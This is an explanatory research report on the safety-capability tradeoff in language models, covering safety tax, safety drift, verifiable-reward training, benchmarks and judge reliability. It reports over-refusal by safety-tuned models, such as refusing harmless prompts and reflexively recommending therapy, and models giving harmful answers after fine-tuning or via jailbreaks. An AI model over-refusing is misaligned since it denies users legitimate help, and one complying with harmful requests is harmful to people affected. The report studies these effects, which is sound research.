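# Does safety tuning make language models less capable or less helpful, and does training with verifiable rewards avoid the tradeoff?

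## What safety training and verifiable-reward training do

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in several stages. In capability training, they try to improve its performance on tasks such as mathematics or coding. In safety tuning, they try to make it refuse harmful requests or handle them safely in some other way. Both adjust the same numerical weights, and each can weaken the other's results.

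This raises two questions, which are easy to confuse because writers use the phrase "safety-capability tradeoff" for both:

- Does safety tuning make a model less capable or less helpful? Researchers call the drop in capability the safety tax, and they measure it against the same model before the tuning. A model can also become less helpful without losing any skill, by refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (over-refusal).
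- Does capability training make a model less safe? The term here is safety drift, the change in how safely a model answers harmful prompts after training aimed at something else.

Safety tuning can reduce a model's capability even when capability training doesn't make it less safe. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 maths problems and complies with 5 of 100 harmful requests. One developer trains it on more refusals, after which it complies with 1 harmful request but solves only 74 problems, a safety tax of six problems. Another developer trains the original model on mathematics, after which it solves 88 problems and still complies with 5 harmful requests, so there is no safety drift. The reverse can also happen, if careless maths training badly weakens the model's refusals and a small round of safety tuning restores them without reducing its maths ability.

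### From a pretrained model to a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A pretrained model can produce many facts but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

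Next comes instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers. They usually follow this with training on human preferences. The result is an instruct model, the kind behind an ordinary chatbot. According to Lambert, the example answers teach format and the basics of following instructions, while preference training mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in capability.

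Reasoning training then teaches the model to write out a long chain of thought before its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) notes that reasoning models are not obviously different in structure from earlier chat models, and that developers build them on well-trained chat models such as DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 and the Llama 3 series. Many reasoning models therefore start from a model that already refuses at least some harmful requests.

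Safety tuning can happen at different points in this sequence. Developers can add refusals to the instruction examples, include harmlessness in the preference data, or run a separate round of safety tuning at the end. The order matters because reasoning training can weaken refusals the model has already learned, and safety tuning can weaken its reasoning if it comes afterward.

### What each method rewards

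An example problem from Wang and colleagues is useful for comparing the methods. A juggler has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The model has to work out how many blue golf balls there are, and the correct answer is 4.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers. In the notation of Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, it maximises

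$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x^*,\,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_t \log p\left(y^*_t \mid x^*, y^*_{<t}\right)\right]$$

where $x^*$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y^*$ is the example answer, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of that answer, given everything before it. If the example answer reads "16 / 2 = 8 golf balls, 8 / 2 = 4 blue golf balls", the model gets credit for making each of those tokens more likely. It gets none for "a quarter of 16 is 4", which is just as correct. The example answers also usually come from people or from another model, so SFT can pull a model towards text that it would hardly have written itself.

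In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers and a second model, the reward model, scores them, so no single wording is treated as correct. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by hired labelers. The labelers then ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which of two answers a labeler would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. For the juggler problem, a clear explanation ending in the correct answer, 4, should score well, but a fluent explanation ending in the wrong answer, 8, may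 also score well if the labelers did not always check the arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. Wang and colleagues define a verifiable reward as the output of a simple deterministic function that judges the outcome, usually as right or wrong. The program may compare the final answer with a known solution, run code against tests, or check a constraint such as a word limit. RLVR became a standard method after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. Cho and colleagues write its objective as

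$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{RLVR}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[f(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the start of training, and $f$ is the checking program, which returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The answers $y$ are on-policy data because $\pi$ generates them. On the juggler problem, $f$ returns 1 for every answer that ends in 4, whatever its wording and even if its reasoning is faulty.

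The last term in the formula is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one model's distribution over answers has moved from another's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL penalty is zero when the trained model behaves identically to the starting model. If the starting model gives a certain answer with probability 0.25 and the trained model gives it with probability 0.5, the logarithm of the ratio is about 0.69. InstructGPT's training used a similar penalty with $\beta$ = 0.02, so this doubling would take about 0.014 off the reward for that answer. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model change a lot. In practice, training also computes the penalty only on the training prompts. If those are all maths problems, the objective doesn't directly measure how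 the answers to harmful requests are changing.

Developers most often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to maximise the RLVR objective. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers to the juggler problem are 4, the correct answer, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer scores about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, so the update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. When all eight are correct, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the checker on that problem.

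Safety tuning uses the same training methods with different data. With SFT, the developer supplies harmful prompts paired with refusals. With RLHF, labelers or another model mark the safer answer as the better one. In verifiable-reward training, a checker that checks for a correct answer, such as the number 4, gives no reward for refusing.

### The alignment tax, 2021–2023

Concern that alignment training reduces capability predates reasoning models. Researchers called this loss the alignment tax, a broader term than safety tax because it covers training on human preferences in general. The early results are now mostly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than current ones and the benchmarks much easier.

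*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested how a prompt, without any safety tuning, affected the performance of Anthropic's language models. The 4,600-word prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. With the prompt, small models wrote worse code, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by nearly the same amount for models of all sizes.

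With RLHF the losses were larger. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, among them DROP, which tests reading comprehension with questions that need some counting or arithmetic. They partly repaired the damage by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text. For the model with 175 billion parameters, the DROP scores (F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) were:

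| Model | With worked examples in the prompt | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 35.27 | 27.53 |
| After SFT | 35.85 | 15.79 |
| After RLHF | 27.78 | 13.08 |
| After RLHF mixed with pretraining text | 33.34 | 15.23 |

With examples in the prompt, the mixing recovered about three quarters of the loss. Without them, it recovered about a seventh, and most of the drop was already there after SFT. The size of the tax and the stage that seems to cause it depend here on whether the prompt includes examples.

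Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, raising the KL penalty on their 1.3-billion-parameter model to 100 times the default. The losses on DROP and on SQuAD, another reading test, did not go away. A KL penalty alone therefore does not preserve every ability a model had, which matters for later arguments about RLVR.

InstructGPT's alignment tax did not come from safety training, however. Labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and nobody trained the model to refuse. When the researchers asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave them advice.

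Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to be harmless as well as helpful. For one set of comparisons, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer. For another, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer. Small models' average scores on seven benchmarks fell after training, a drop the researchers call a severe tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and scored about the same when it contained some. The researchers answer "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the capability of large models.

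Size does not fully explain the difference, because the InstructGPT model that lost so much on DROP was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest. The two groups also trained their models differently and used mostly different benchmarks. Anthropic's seven did not include DROP or translation, on which InstructGPT did badly. Bai and colleagues add that they collected their feedback with the 52-billion-parameter models, which may have favoured the larger sizes.

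At an earlier stage of the same project, however, many of the trained models were less helpful because they gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to too much training for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Declining to answer is easy to learn, and their data marked the worse answer to a provocation without showing what a good one would look like. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. A model can thus keep its benchmark scores and still become less useful, which is why this report considers capability and helpfulness separately.

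In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on human preferences and found that as its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. They compared several remedies, including early stopping and penalties on changes to the weights, and each protected the old abilities but reduced the reward. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF came close to the best compromise. A refined version, which averaged different layers in different proportions, raised the reading score of the chat model Zephyr-7B-β from 37.47 to 38.93 and slightly improved its win rate against GPT-4. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the alignment tax but does not eliminate it.

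In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied how later training affects safety, rather than how alignment training affects capability. In one experiment, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers with no harmful purpose. They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5. After one pass over Alpaca, 31.8% of the responses received the worst rating. Mixing 250 safety examples into the data lowered this to 21.8%, but with 1,000 it was 22.1%, so the extra examples did not help further. In all three cases, the model was less safe than before fine-tuning.

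Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may forget its earlier safety tuning, or training it to be useful may weaken its caution. They also found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, so some of it depends on how the developer runs the training. They used only SFT, which left open whether other kinds of capability training would cause the same damage.

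### What verifiable rewards are supposed to avoid

In 2025 researchers reported that safety tuning made reasoning models worse at reasoning, and called this loss the safety tax. The same year Cho and colleagues claimed that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve a model's mathematics and coding without the safety drift that supervised fine-tuning causes. They also proved that this drift vanishes in an idealised mathematical model if success on the task is statistically independent of safety.

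The claim concerns only capability training. If a model complies with 40 of 100 harmful requests before RLVR, zero safety drift means it complies with 40 afterwards. The developer still needs safety tuning to lower that number. That tuning may weaken the model's reasoning or make it refuse more harmless requests, and RLVR on maths problems does not reduce either effect.

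## How capability, harmfulness and over-refusal are measured

To tell whether training has made a model less capable, less safe or less helpful, researchers need three numbers: the share of capability problems it solves, its harmful-answer rate on harmful requests, and its over-refusal rate on harmless ones. Leaving out any one of them can make a bad result look good. Here are a starting model and three retrained versions of it, with invented numbers:

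| Model | Maths problems solved | Harmful-answer rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 40% | 5% |
| Version A | 80% | 2% | 70% |
| Version B | 55% | 5% | 6% |
| Version C | 82% | 60% | 1% |

Version A looks like a clear success if you ignore the last column. In the extreme case, a model that refuses every request has a perfect harmful-answer rate of 0%. Version B looks good without a maths test, and version C looks good without a test on harmful requests.

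*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compares four open models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, three tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth tended to refuse more of both. If the tests had included only harmful requests, reasoning would have seemed to make three models less safe and one safer.

### The safety tax and its starting point

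Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, a method for safety-tuning reasoning models, define the safety tax as

$$\text{safety tax} = \max\left(0,\; R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}\right)$$

where $R_{\text{before}}$ and $R_{\text{after}}$ are the model's average scores on reasoning problems before and after safety tuning. A rise from 80 to 83 therefore counts as a tax of 0, not −3.

Because the formula discards gains, chance alone can produce a measured tax. If safety tuning has no real effect but scores are equally likely to rise or fall by 3 points between tests, the measured tax will be 3 half the time and 0 the other half, or 1.5 on average. The result also depends on whether researchers average their benchmarks before applying the formula. For one model with 14 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues report that the average over five benchmarks rose from 73.35 to 73.84, which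 means no tax, even though the score on one of the five, the knowledge test MMLU, fell by about 3 points.

The formula's result depends on the starting model, so researchers need to name it. Suppose an instruct model solves 60% of maths problems and answers 5% of harmful requests. Reasoning training raises these figures to 80% and 40%, and safety tuning then lowers them to 74% and 10%. If the reasoning model is the starting point, the tax is 6 points and the final model is much safer. There is no tax relative to the instruct model, but the share of harmful requests answered has risen from 5% to 10%.

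The right starting point for a released model can be hard to identify. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compare a Nemotron model from Nvidia, which they list as trained with reinforcement learning, with an instruct model from the Qwen2.5 family. They note in a footnote that Nvidia started from a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Any difference in safety therefore combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which must be separated to answer this report's question.

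A model may also refuse few harmful prompts before training with verifiable rewards, which leaves few refusals for that training to reduce. When Cho and colleagues tested models at that stage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 14.3% of one set of harmful prompts, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no instruction tuning, gave harmful answers to 62.6%.

### The test sets

Three sets of harmful prompts appear often in this research. BeaverTails is a large public dataset made to help developers train safer models, so a model may do well on it because it was trained on similar questions. Cho and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 prompts from it. HarmBench has a test set of 400 harmful requests sorted by type of harm. All are single text messages, so the set doesn't test long conversations or agents that use tools. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts on subjects such as hate, non-violent crime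 and illegal goods. Newer models refuse nearly everything in the standard sets, which leaves little room to detect an improvement, so Ri and colleagues used 2,500 prompts from harder benchmarks.

Over-refusal tests consist of harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest has 250 of them, along with 200 genuinely harmful ones for contrast. Many of the harmless requests look harmful because of one word, such as "kill" in "How to kill a Python process?", and a model can learn to handle such words while still refusing subtler harmless questions. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000. Language models wrote and screened them, so some may deserve a refusal. The choice of test makes a big difference. Sun and colleagues found that one safety-tuned model refused 30% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 51% of those in another set, FalseReject.

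Researchers mostly measure reasoning with questions whose short answers a program can check. The Diamond subset of GPQA has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. MATH500 has 500 competition problems. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year. On AIME, one extra mistake lowers the score by 3.3 points, and the standard error is about 9 points for a model that solves about half the problems. On MATH500 the standard error is closer to 2 points, but the 14-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues started from already scored 94%. None of these benchmarks measures how well a model writes or whether it can finish a long piece of work.

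### Judging the answers

A maths problem has an answer key, but a harmful request doesn't. Researchers usually leave the verdict to another model, of which there are three common kinds:

- A binary classifier gives a yes or no. The best known comes with HarmBench and shares its name, so a study can use the HarmBench classifier on prompts from somewhere else, as Cho and colleagues did.
- A scoring model rates severity. Cho and colleagues also used one that gives each answer a score from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful).
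- A general language model can follow written instructions for grading. Yong and Bach gave GPT-5 a scale from 1 to 5.

Graded scores give more information, but different changes can produce the same average. If the average over 100 answers rises by 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 4, twenty answers may have become one point worse, or five may have gone from completely safe to as harmful as possible. To report a rate, researchers also have to choose a cut-off. Yong and Bach count every score above 1 as harmful, although a 2 can mean general and vague guidance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic judges, uses a cut-off of 3 on another five-point scale.

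The two scales also measure different things. Yong and Bach instructed GPT-5 to grade the content of an answer and ignore how willing the model sounds. The people who labelled answers for the audit looked for intent to comply, even if the instructions in the answer would fail. If a model willingly gave a useless guide to picking a lock, the answer could score 1 on Yong and Bach's scale and 5 on the audit's.

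These judges sometimes disagree with people. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety classifiers on 100 answers, half of them harmful. Accuracy ranged from 70% for ShieldGemma, which missed half of the harmful answers, to 93% for WildGuard, with the HarmBench classifier at 83%. Over-refusal may be harder to judge than harm. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers checked a judge on deliberately difficult cases and agreed with 91% of its verdicts on harmful answers but only 79% of its verdicts on refusals of harmless requests. Finer scales also reduce agreement. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which covers Indian languages, people and the judge agreed on 81–84% of safe-or-unsafe verdicts, but less often on scores from 1 to 5.

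Raw agreement can flatter a judge when most answers fall on one side. If a person and a judge each call 90% of answers harmful at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of models acting as mental health counsellors, a judge agreed with experts on 78–87% of conversations, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39.

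The audit found much worse results. It compared several judges with human labels on 6,642 answers, most of them to prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and average accuracy was barely above 50% on a balanced set. But people labelled only answers that another judge, a model trained for StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the figure does not apply to an ordinary test. The published counts also imply that 22% of the flagged answers were really harmful, while the percentages printed beside them give 78%. A more widely useful finding is that judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. Ri and colleagues rely on a vote among four classifiers, which helps against random errors but not against shared ones.

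Classifier errors that change with training distort measurements of safety drift more than constant errors do. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 answers as stories. People gave the stories the same labels as the original answers, but the share of harmful answers that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%, while its false alarms on harmless answers fell from 22% to 14%. If these error rates held elsewhere and 25% of a model's answers were truly harmful in either style, the classifier would label 0.25 × 0.88 + 0.75 × 0.22 = 38.5% of answers harmful in the original style and 26.5% as stories. Reasoning training changes how a model writes, so part of an apparent change in safety may be due to style.

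### How the set-up changes the result

Instruct models learn to refuse within a particular chat format, which often includes a system message (general instructions placed before the conversation). To keep conditions as generic as possible, Cho and colleagues ran their safety tests with a minimal template that had no system message and began every reply with "Let's think step by step." This template could raise the starting model's rate of harmful answers, which would leave less room for later training to increase it. Yong and Bach instead used the system messages that each model's developer recommends.

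Changing the system message can greatly alter the measured drift. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. With a neutral system message, the average toxicity score was 17.7 for the instruct models and 31.4 for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, a difference of 13.7 points. When the message prohibited toxic output, the scores were 13.5 and 20.9, a difference of 7.4 points.

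Limits on output length matter most when measuring capability. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought, on 1,319 grade-school maths problems. With a limit of 512 tokens, the model solved 93.1% without a chain of thought and 56.9% with one. The two modes scored the same only when the limit was raised to 2,048 tokens. On MATH500, the model still did worse with a chain of thought at 2,048 tokens, scoring 54.8% against 68.4% without one.

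Most of the loss came from chains of thought that ran out of room. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of them finished, and those were right 99.0% of the time. The rest were right 31.8% of the time, which gives

$$0.374 \times 99.0\% + 0.626 \times 31.8\% = 56.9\%$$

Now suppose safety tuning adds a short discussion of whether each request is safe, and as a result only 30% of the chains finish. If both accuracies stay the same, the total falls to 52.0%. The study would report a safety tax of about 5 points, although the model reasons as well as before and a higher limit would remove the loss.

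Some studies also set different limits on thinking length for different tests. Yong and Bach allowed 500 tokens of thinking in their safety tests and up to 8,000 in their capability tests, so their two sets of results describe the same model under different conditions. If a model would have decided to refuse after 2,000 tokens, the 500-token limit cuts it off first. But Ri and colleagues found that the decision to refuse or comply rarely changes after the first fifth of the thinking, which suggests that a 500-token limit has little effect on safety results when the full chain would have been under about 2,500 tokens.

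Finally, researchers have to decide whether to judge the reasoning as well as the answer. Ri and colleagues, Yong and Bach, and Kini and colleagues all judge only the answer. This makes sense for a product that hides the reasoning, but users who can read it may find harmful details there even when the answer is a refusal. Sun and colleagues used a benchmark that scores answers and reasoning separately, and DeepSeek-R1 passed on 94.6% of its answers but only 38.0% of its reasoning.

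### Small changes and no change

The most precise way to measure drift is to give the same prompts to a model before and after training and look at the paired differences. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful prompts, a model answers 100 harmfully before training and 110 afterwards. Behind this rise of 1 percentage point, $b$ = 30 prompts have gone from safe to harmful answers and $c$ = 20 have gone the other way. The standard error of the difference is

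$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{50 - 0.1}}{1000} \approx 0.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the researchers had used two separate sets of 1,000 prompts, it would have been about 1.4 points. Pairing removes the variation from some prompts being easier to refuse than others.

Cho and colleagues used paired differences to test whether training had made models more harmful. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if training had no effect. For training with verifiable rewards, the p-values were 0.971 for the harm score and 1.000 for the harmful-answer rate. Cho and colleagues took these results as evidence that the models remained safe.

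A large p-value doesn't show that nothing changed. If four answers become harmful and two become safe in a test of 40 prompts, the harmful-answer rate rises by 5 points. But the p-value is 0.34, because four or more of the six changes would often be harmful even if changes in either direction were equally likely. Small studies can produce large p-values even when there is a real effect. The p-value of 1.000 in Cho and colleagues' results has a different cause. They tested only for an increase in harm, and the harmful-answer rate fell by 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1).

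To support a claim of no meaningful change, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest change they would consider unimportant, and then test whether they can rule out changes larger than that in either direction. With a margin of 2 percentage points, the test on these figures goes as follows:

1. The confidence interval is 1.8 points wide, so the standard error is 1.8 / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.46.
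2. To rule out a rise of 2 points or more, compute (−3.2 − 2) / 0.46 ≈ −11.3. This is far below the threshold of −1.645 for a test at the 5% level, so the data rule out such a rise.
3. To rule out a fall of 2 points or more, compute (−3.2 + 2) / 0.46 ≈ −2.6. This would have to be above +1.645, so the data do not rule out such a fall.

The harmful-answer rate therefore fails the equivalence test, but only because it improved too much. The harm score, which runs from 0 to 4, passes with an equivalence margin of 0.1 because its whole confidence interval, from −0.040 to 0.006, lies within that margin. Both results are better evidence than the p-values that training did not make these models more harmful on average.

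The choice of margin should take the starting rate into account, because a rise of 2 points matters little if that rate is 60% but doubles a rate of 2%. The calculation also treats all the paired differences as independent, although Cho and colleagues pooled several models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, and gave them the same prompts. The interval does not show how much the result would vary with another training run or another family of models. A pooled average can also hide a rise in one model behind a fall in another.

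Claims that safety tuning doesn't reduce capability need the same treatment. Suppose that after tuning, a model fails two of 30 AIME problems it used to solve and solves two it used to fail. Its measured accuracy hasn't changed, but the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points, so a test of this size can't rule out a substantial loss.

### KL divergence on safety prompts

Besides penalising KL divergence during training, researchers can measure it afterwards on prompts that matter for safety. Kini and colleagues did this with answers sampled from the trained model. Their results for models with 1.5 billion parameters were:

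| Prompts | Instruction tuning | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | SFT | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about recent news | 13.35 | 8.47 | 294.32 | 12.27 |
| Moral judgements | 8.59 | 19.28 | 409.57 | 26.59 |
| Prompts that draw out toxic text | 23.38 | 345.65 | 474.24 | 357.40 |

The first column of figures compares an instruct model with the pretrained model it was built from, and the others compare a reasoning model with that instruct model. Distillation here means training on the output of a stronger reasoning model. Kini and colleagues found that the models with the largest divergence also tended to get worse on their tests of safety and related qualities. On the first two kinds of prompt, reinforcement learning seems to have changed the model far less than SFT did, but on the third the gap is much smaller. The starting model also complicates this comparison, because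 DeepScaleR, the model in the GRPO column, was trained from the distilled model in the last column, so its figures include the effect of distillation.

KL divergence can be a useful warning that behaviour has changed, but it has several limits. It adds up over every token, so long answers inflate it. An average difference of 0.05 per token comes to 5 over 100 tokens and 100 over 2,000. For a reasoning model, with reasoning $z$ and answer $y$, it splits into two parts:

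$$D_{\text{KL}}(y,z) = D_{\text{KL}}(z) + \mathbb{E}_z\left[D_{\text{KL}}(y \mid z)\right]$$

The first part can be very large because the model has learned to reason at length, even if it still refuses the same requests. KL divergence also doesn't show the direction of a change, so it may be as large for a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests as for one that has learned to answer them. Kini and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal.

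A low average can also be misleading, because it can include a large change on a few prompts. Suppose a model refused each of 100 harmful prompts with probability 0.99, and training changes its behavior on only one, where it now complies with probability 0.99. If we count only whether the model refuses or complies, the divergence on that prompt is about 4.5, but the average over all 100 prompts is 0.045.

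## Experiments on reasoning ability after safety tuning

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "safety tax". It tested what happens when developers first train a model to reason and then train it to refuse harmful requests, a simplified version of the order DeepSeek used for R1. It found a large loss of reasoning ability. Later experiments with other data and training settings found smaller losses or none.

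### The safety-tax experiment

Huang and colleagues skipped the reasoning training by downloading s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that its developers had built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They then used SFT to adjust all of its weights on 1,000 safety examples, going through the examples five times. They made two versions, each with a different dataset:

- DirectRefusal pairs harmful requests with refusals. The chain of thought before every refusal is the same six words: "I should not answer this question!"
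- SafeChain pairs harmful requests with long chains of thought that vary with the request. In one example, the text considers why somebody would want classified details of FBI investigations, goes over the law and the possible harm, and settles on a polite refusal.

To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each model 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails and judged the answers with the classifier made for that dataset.

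| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal removed almost all the harmful answers but cut the model's average score by about half. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered the average score by 7 points.

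The 7-point loss is less certain than the 31-point loss from DirectRefusal. AIME has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average, so three extra mistakes on it account for nearly half of the 7-point loss. Still, the model also got 14 more questions wrong on GPQA and 21 more on MATH500. The 31-point loss is far too large to be chance, with 214 more mistakes on MATH500 alone.

The safety results probably overstate how safe DirectRefusal makes a model, because its examples come from a refusal dataset based on BeaverTails, which also supplied the test prompts. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) later tuned a smaller model separately on DirectRefusal and two unrelated datasets. On three other safety tests, all three versions averaged at least 98% safe answers. On BeaverTails, 1.2% of answers were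 harmful after tuning on DirectRefusal, compared with 17.1% and 40.0% after tuning on the other two datasets.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, this time measuring reasoning only with GPQA:

| Model | Measure | Before safety tuning | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | GPQA | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 |
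| | Harmful-answer rate | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | GPQA | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 |
| | Harmful-answer rate | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

After training on SafeChain, LIMO got 16 more of the 198 GPQA questions wrong, and its rate of harmful answers rose by one percentage point. The DeepSeek model got only two more questions wrong, which could easily be chance, but its rate of harmful answers fell by less than half. Huang and colleagues suggest that its accuracy fell so little because another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's chains of thought, so they resembled what this model would have written.

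The study did not measure over-refusal. It also used only SFT for the safety stage, whereas DeepSeek used reinforcement learning.

### Comparing with the instruct model

Both safety-tuned versions reason worse than s1.1-32B. Compared with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model s1.1 was trained from, the SafeChain version still scores 15.6 points higher in reasoning. The DirectRefusal version scores 8.3 points lower, so its safety tuning more than erased the gain from reasoning training.

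Neither version beat the instruct model on both reasoning and safety. The SafeChain version reasoned better but gave harmful answers nearly twice as often (30.8% against 16.7%). The LIMO model trained on SafeChain did worse, answering only two more GPQA questions correctly than the instruct model while also giving nearly twice as many harmful answers.

This comparison is doubtful for the DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues treat the instruct model as its starting point, but *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the DeepSeek model as a descendant of Qwen2.5-32B, the pretrained model without instruction tuning.

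### The conflict over SafeChain

Jiang and colleagues tested 12 reasoning models and found that none was very safe on both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They then created the SafeChain dataset, and report that tuning two reasoning models on it made them safer and preserved their performance on six maths and coding benchmarks. Huang and colleagues say their own results contradict this.

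The two groups used different training data and different models. SafeChain has about 40,000 examples, and Huang and colleagues used 1,000 of them, all plain harmful requests. The small loss in the DeepSeek model suggests that the result depends on which model a developer tunes.

How the coding tests are run may be another reason. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, noticed that a common program for running these tests starts each reply with a sentence announcing a Python script. This lowers a reasoning model's score because the model writes code without thinking first, and raises the score of a safety-tuned model that would otherwise have refused to write any. They suspect this explains why the SafeChain study reported unusually low coding scores before safety tuning and high ones afterward, but it would not explain the maths results.

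The small loss in reasoning ability from training on SafeChain may also reflect how little the training changes a model's behavior. In a comparison by Yong and Bach, a model trained on SafeChain gave harmful answers to 22.3% of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 7.8% for one trained on STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 examples whose chains of thought refer to written safety policies. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, the figures were 47.0% and 21.4%. A fair comparison of two safety datasets should therefore measure how much reasoning ability a model loses with each one for the same gain in safety.

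### Lost ability or failure to answer

A model can do worse on a maths test because it can no longer solve the problems or because it no longer attempts them. Huang and colleagues did not separate these two causes, but other results suggest that the second explains part of the loss.

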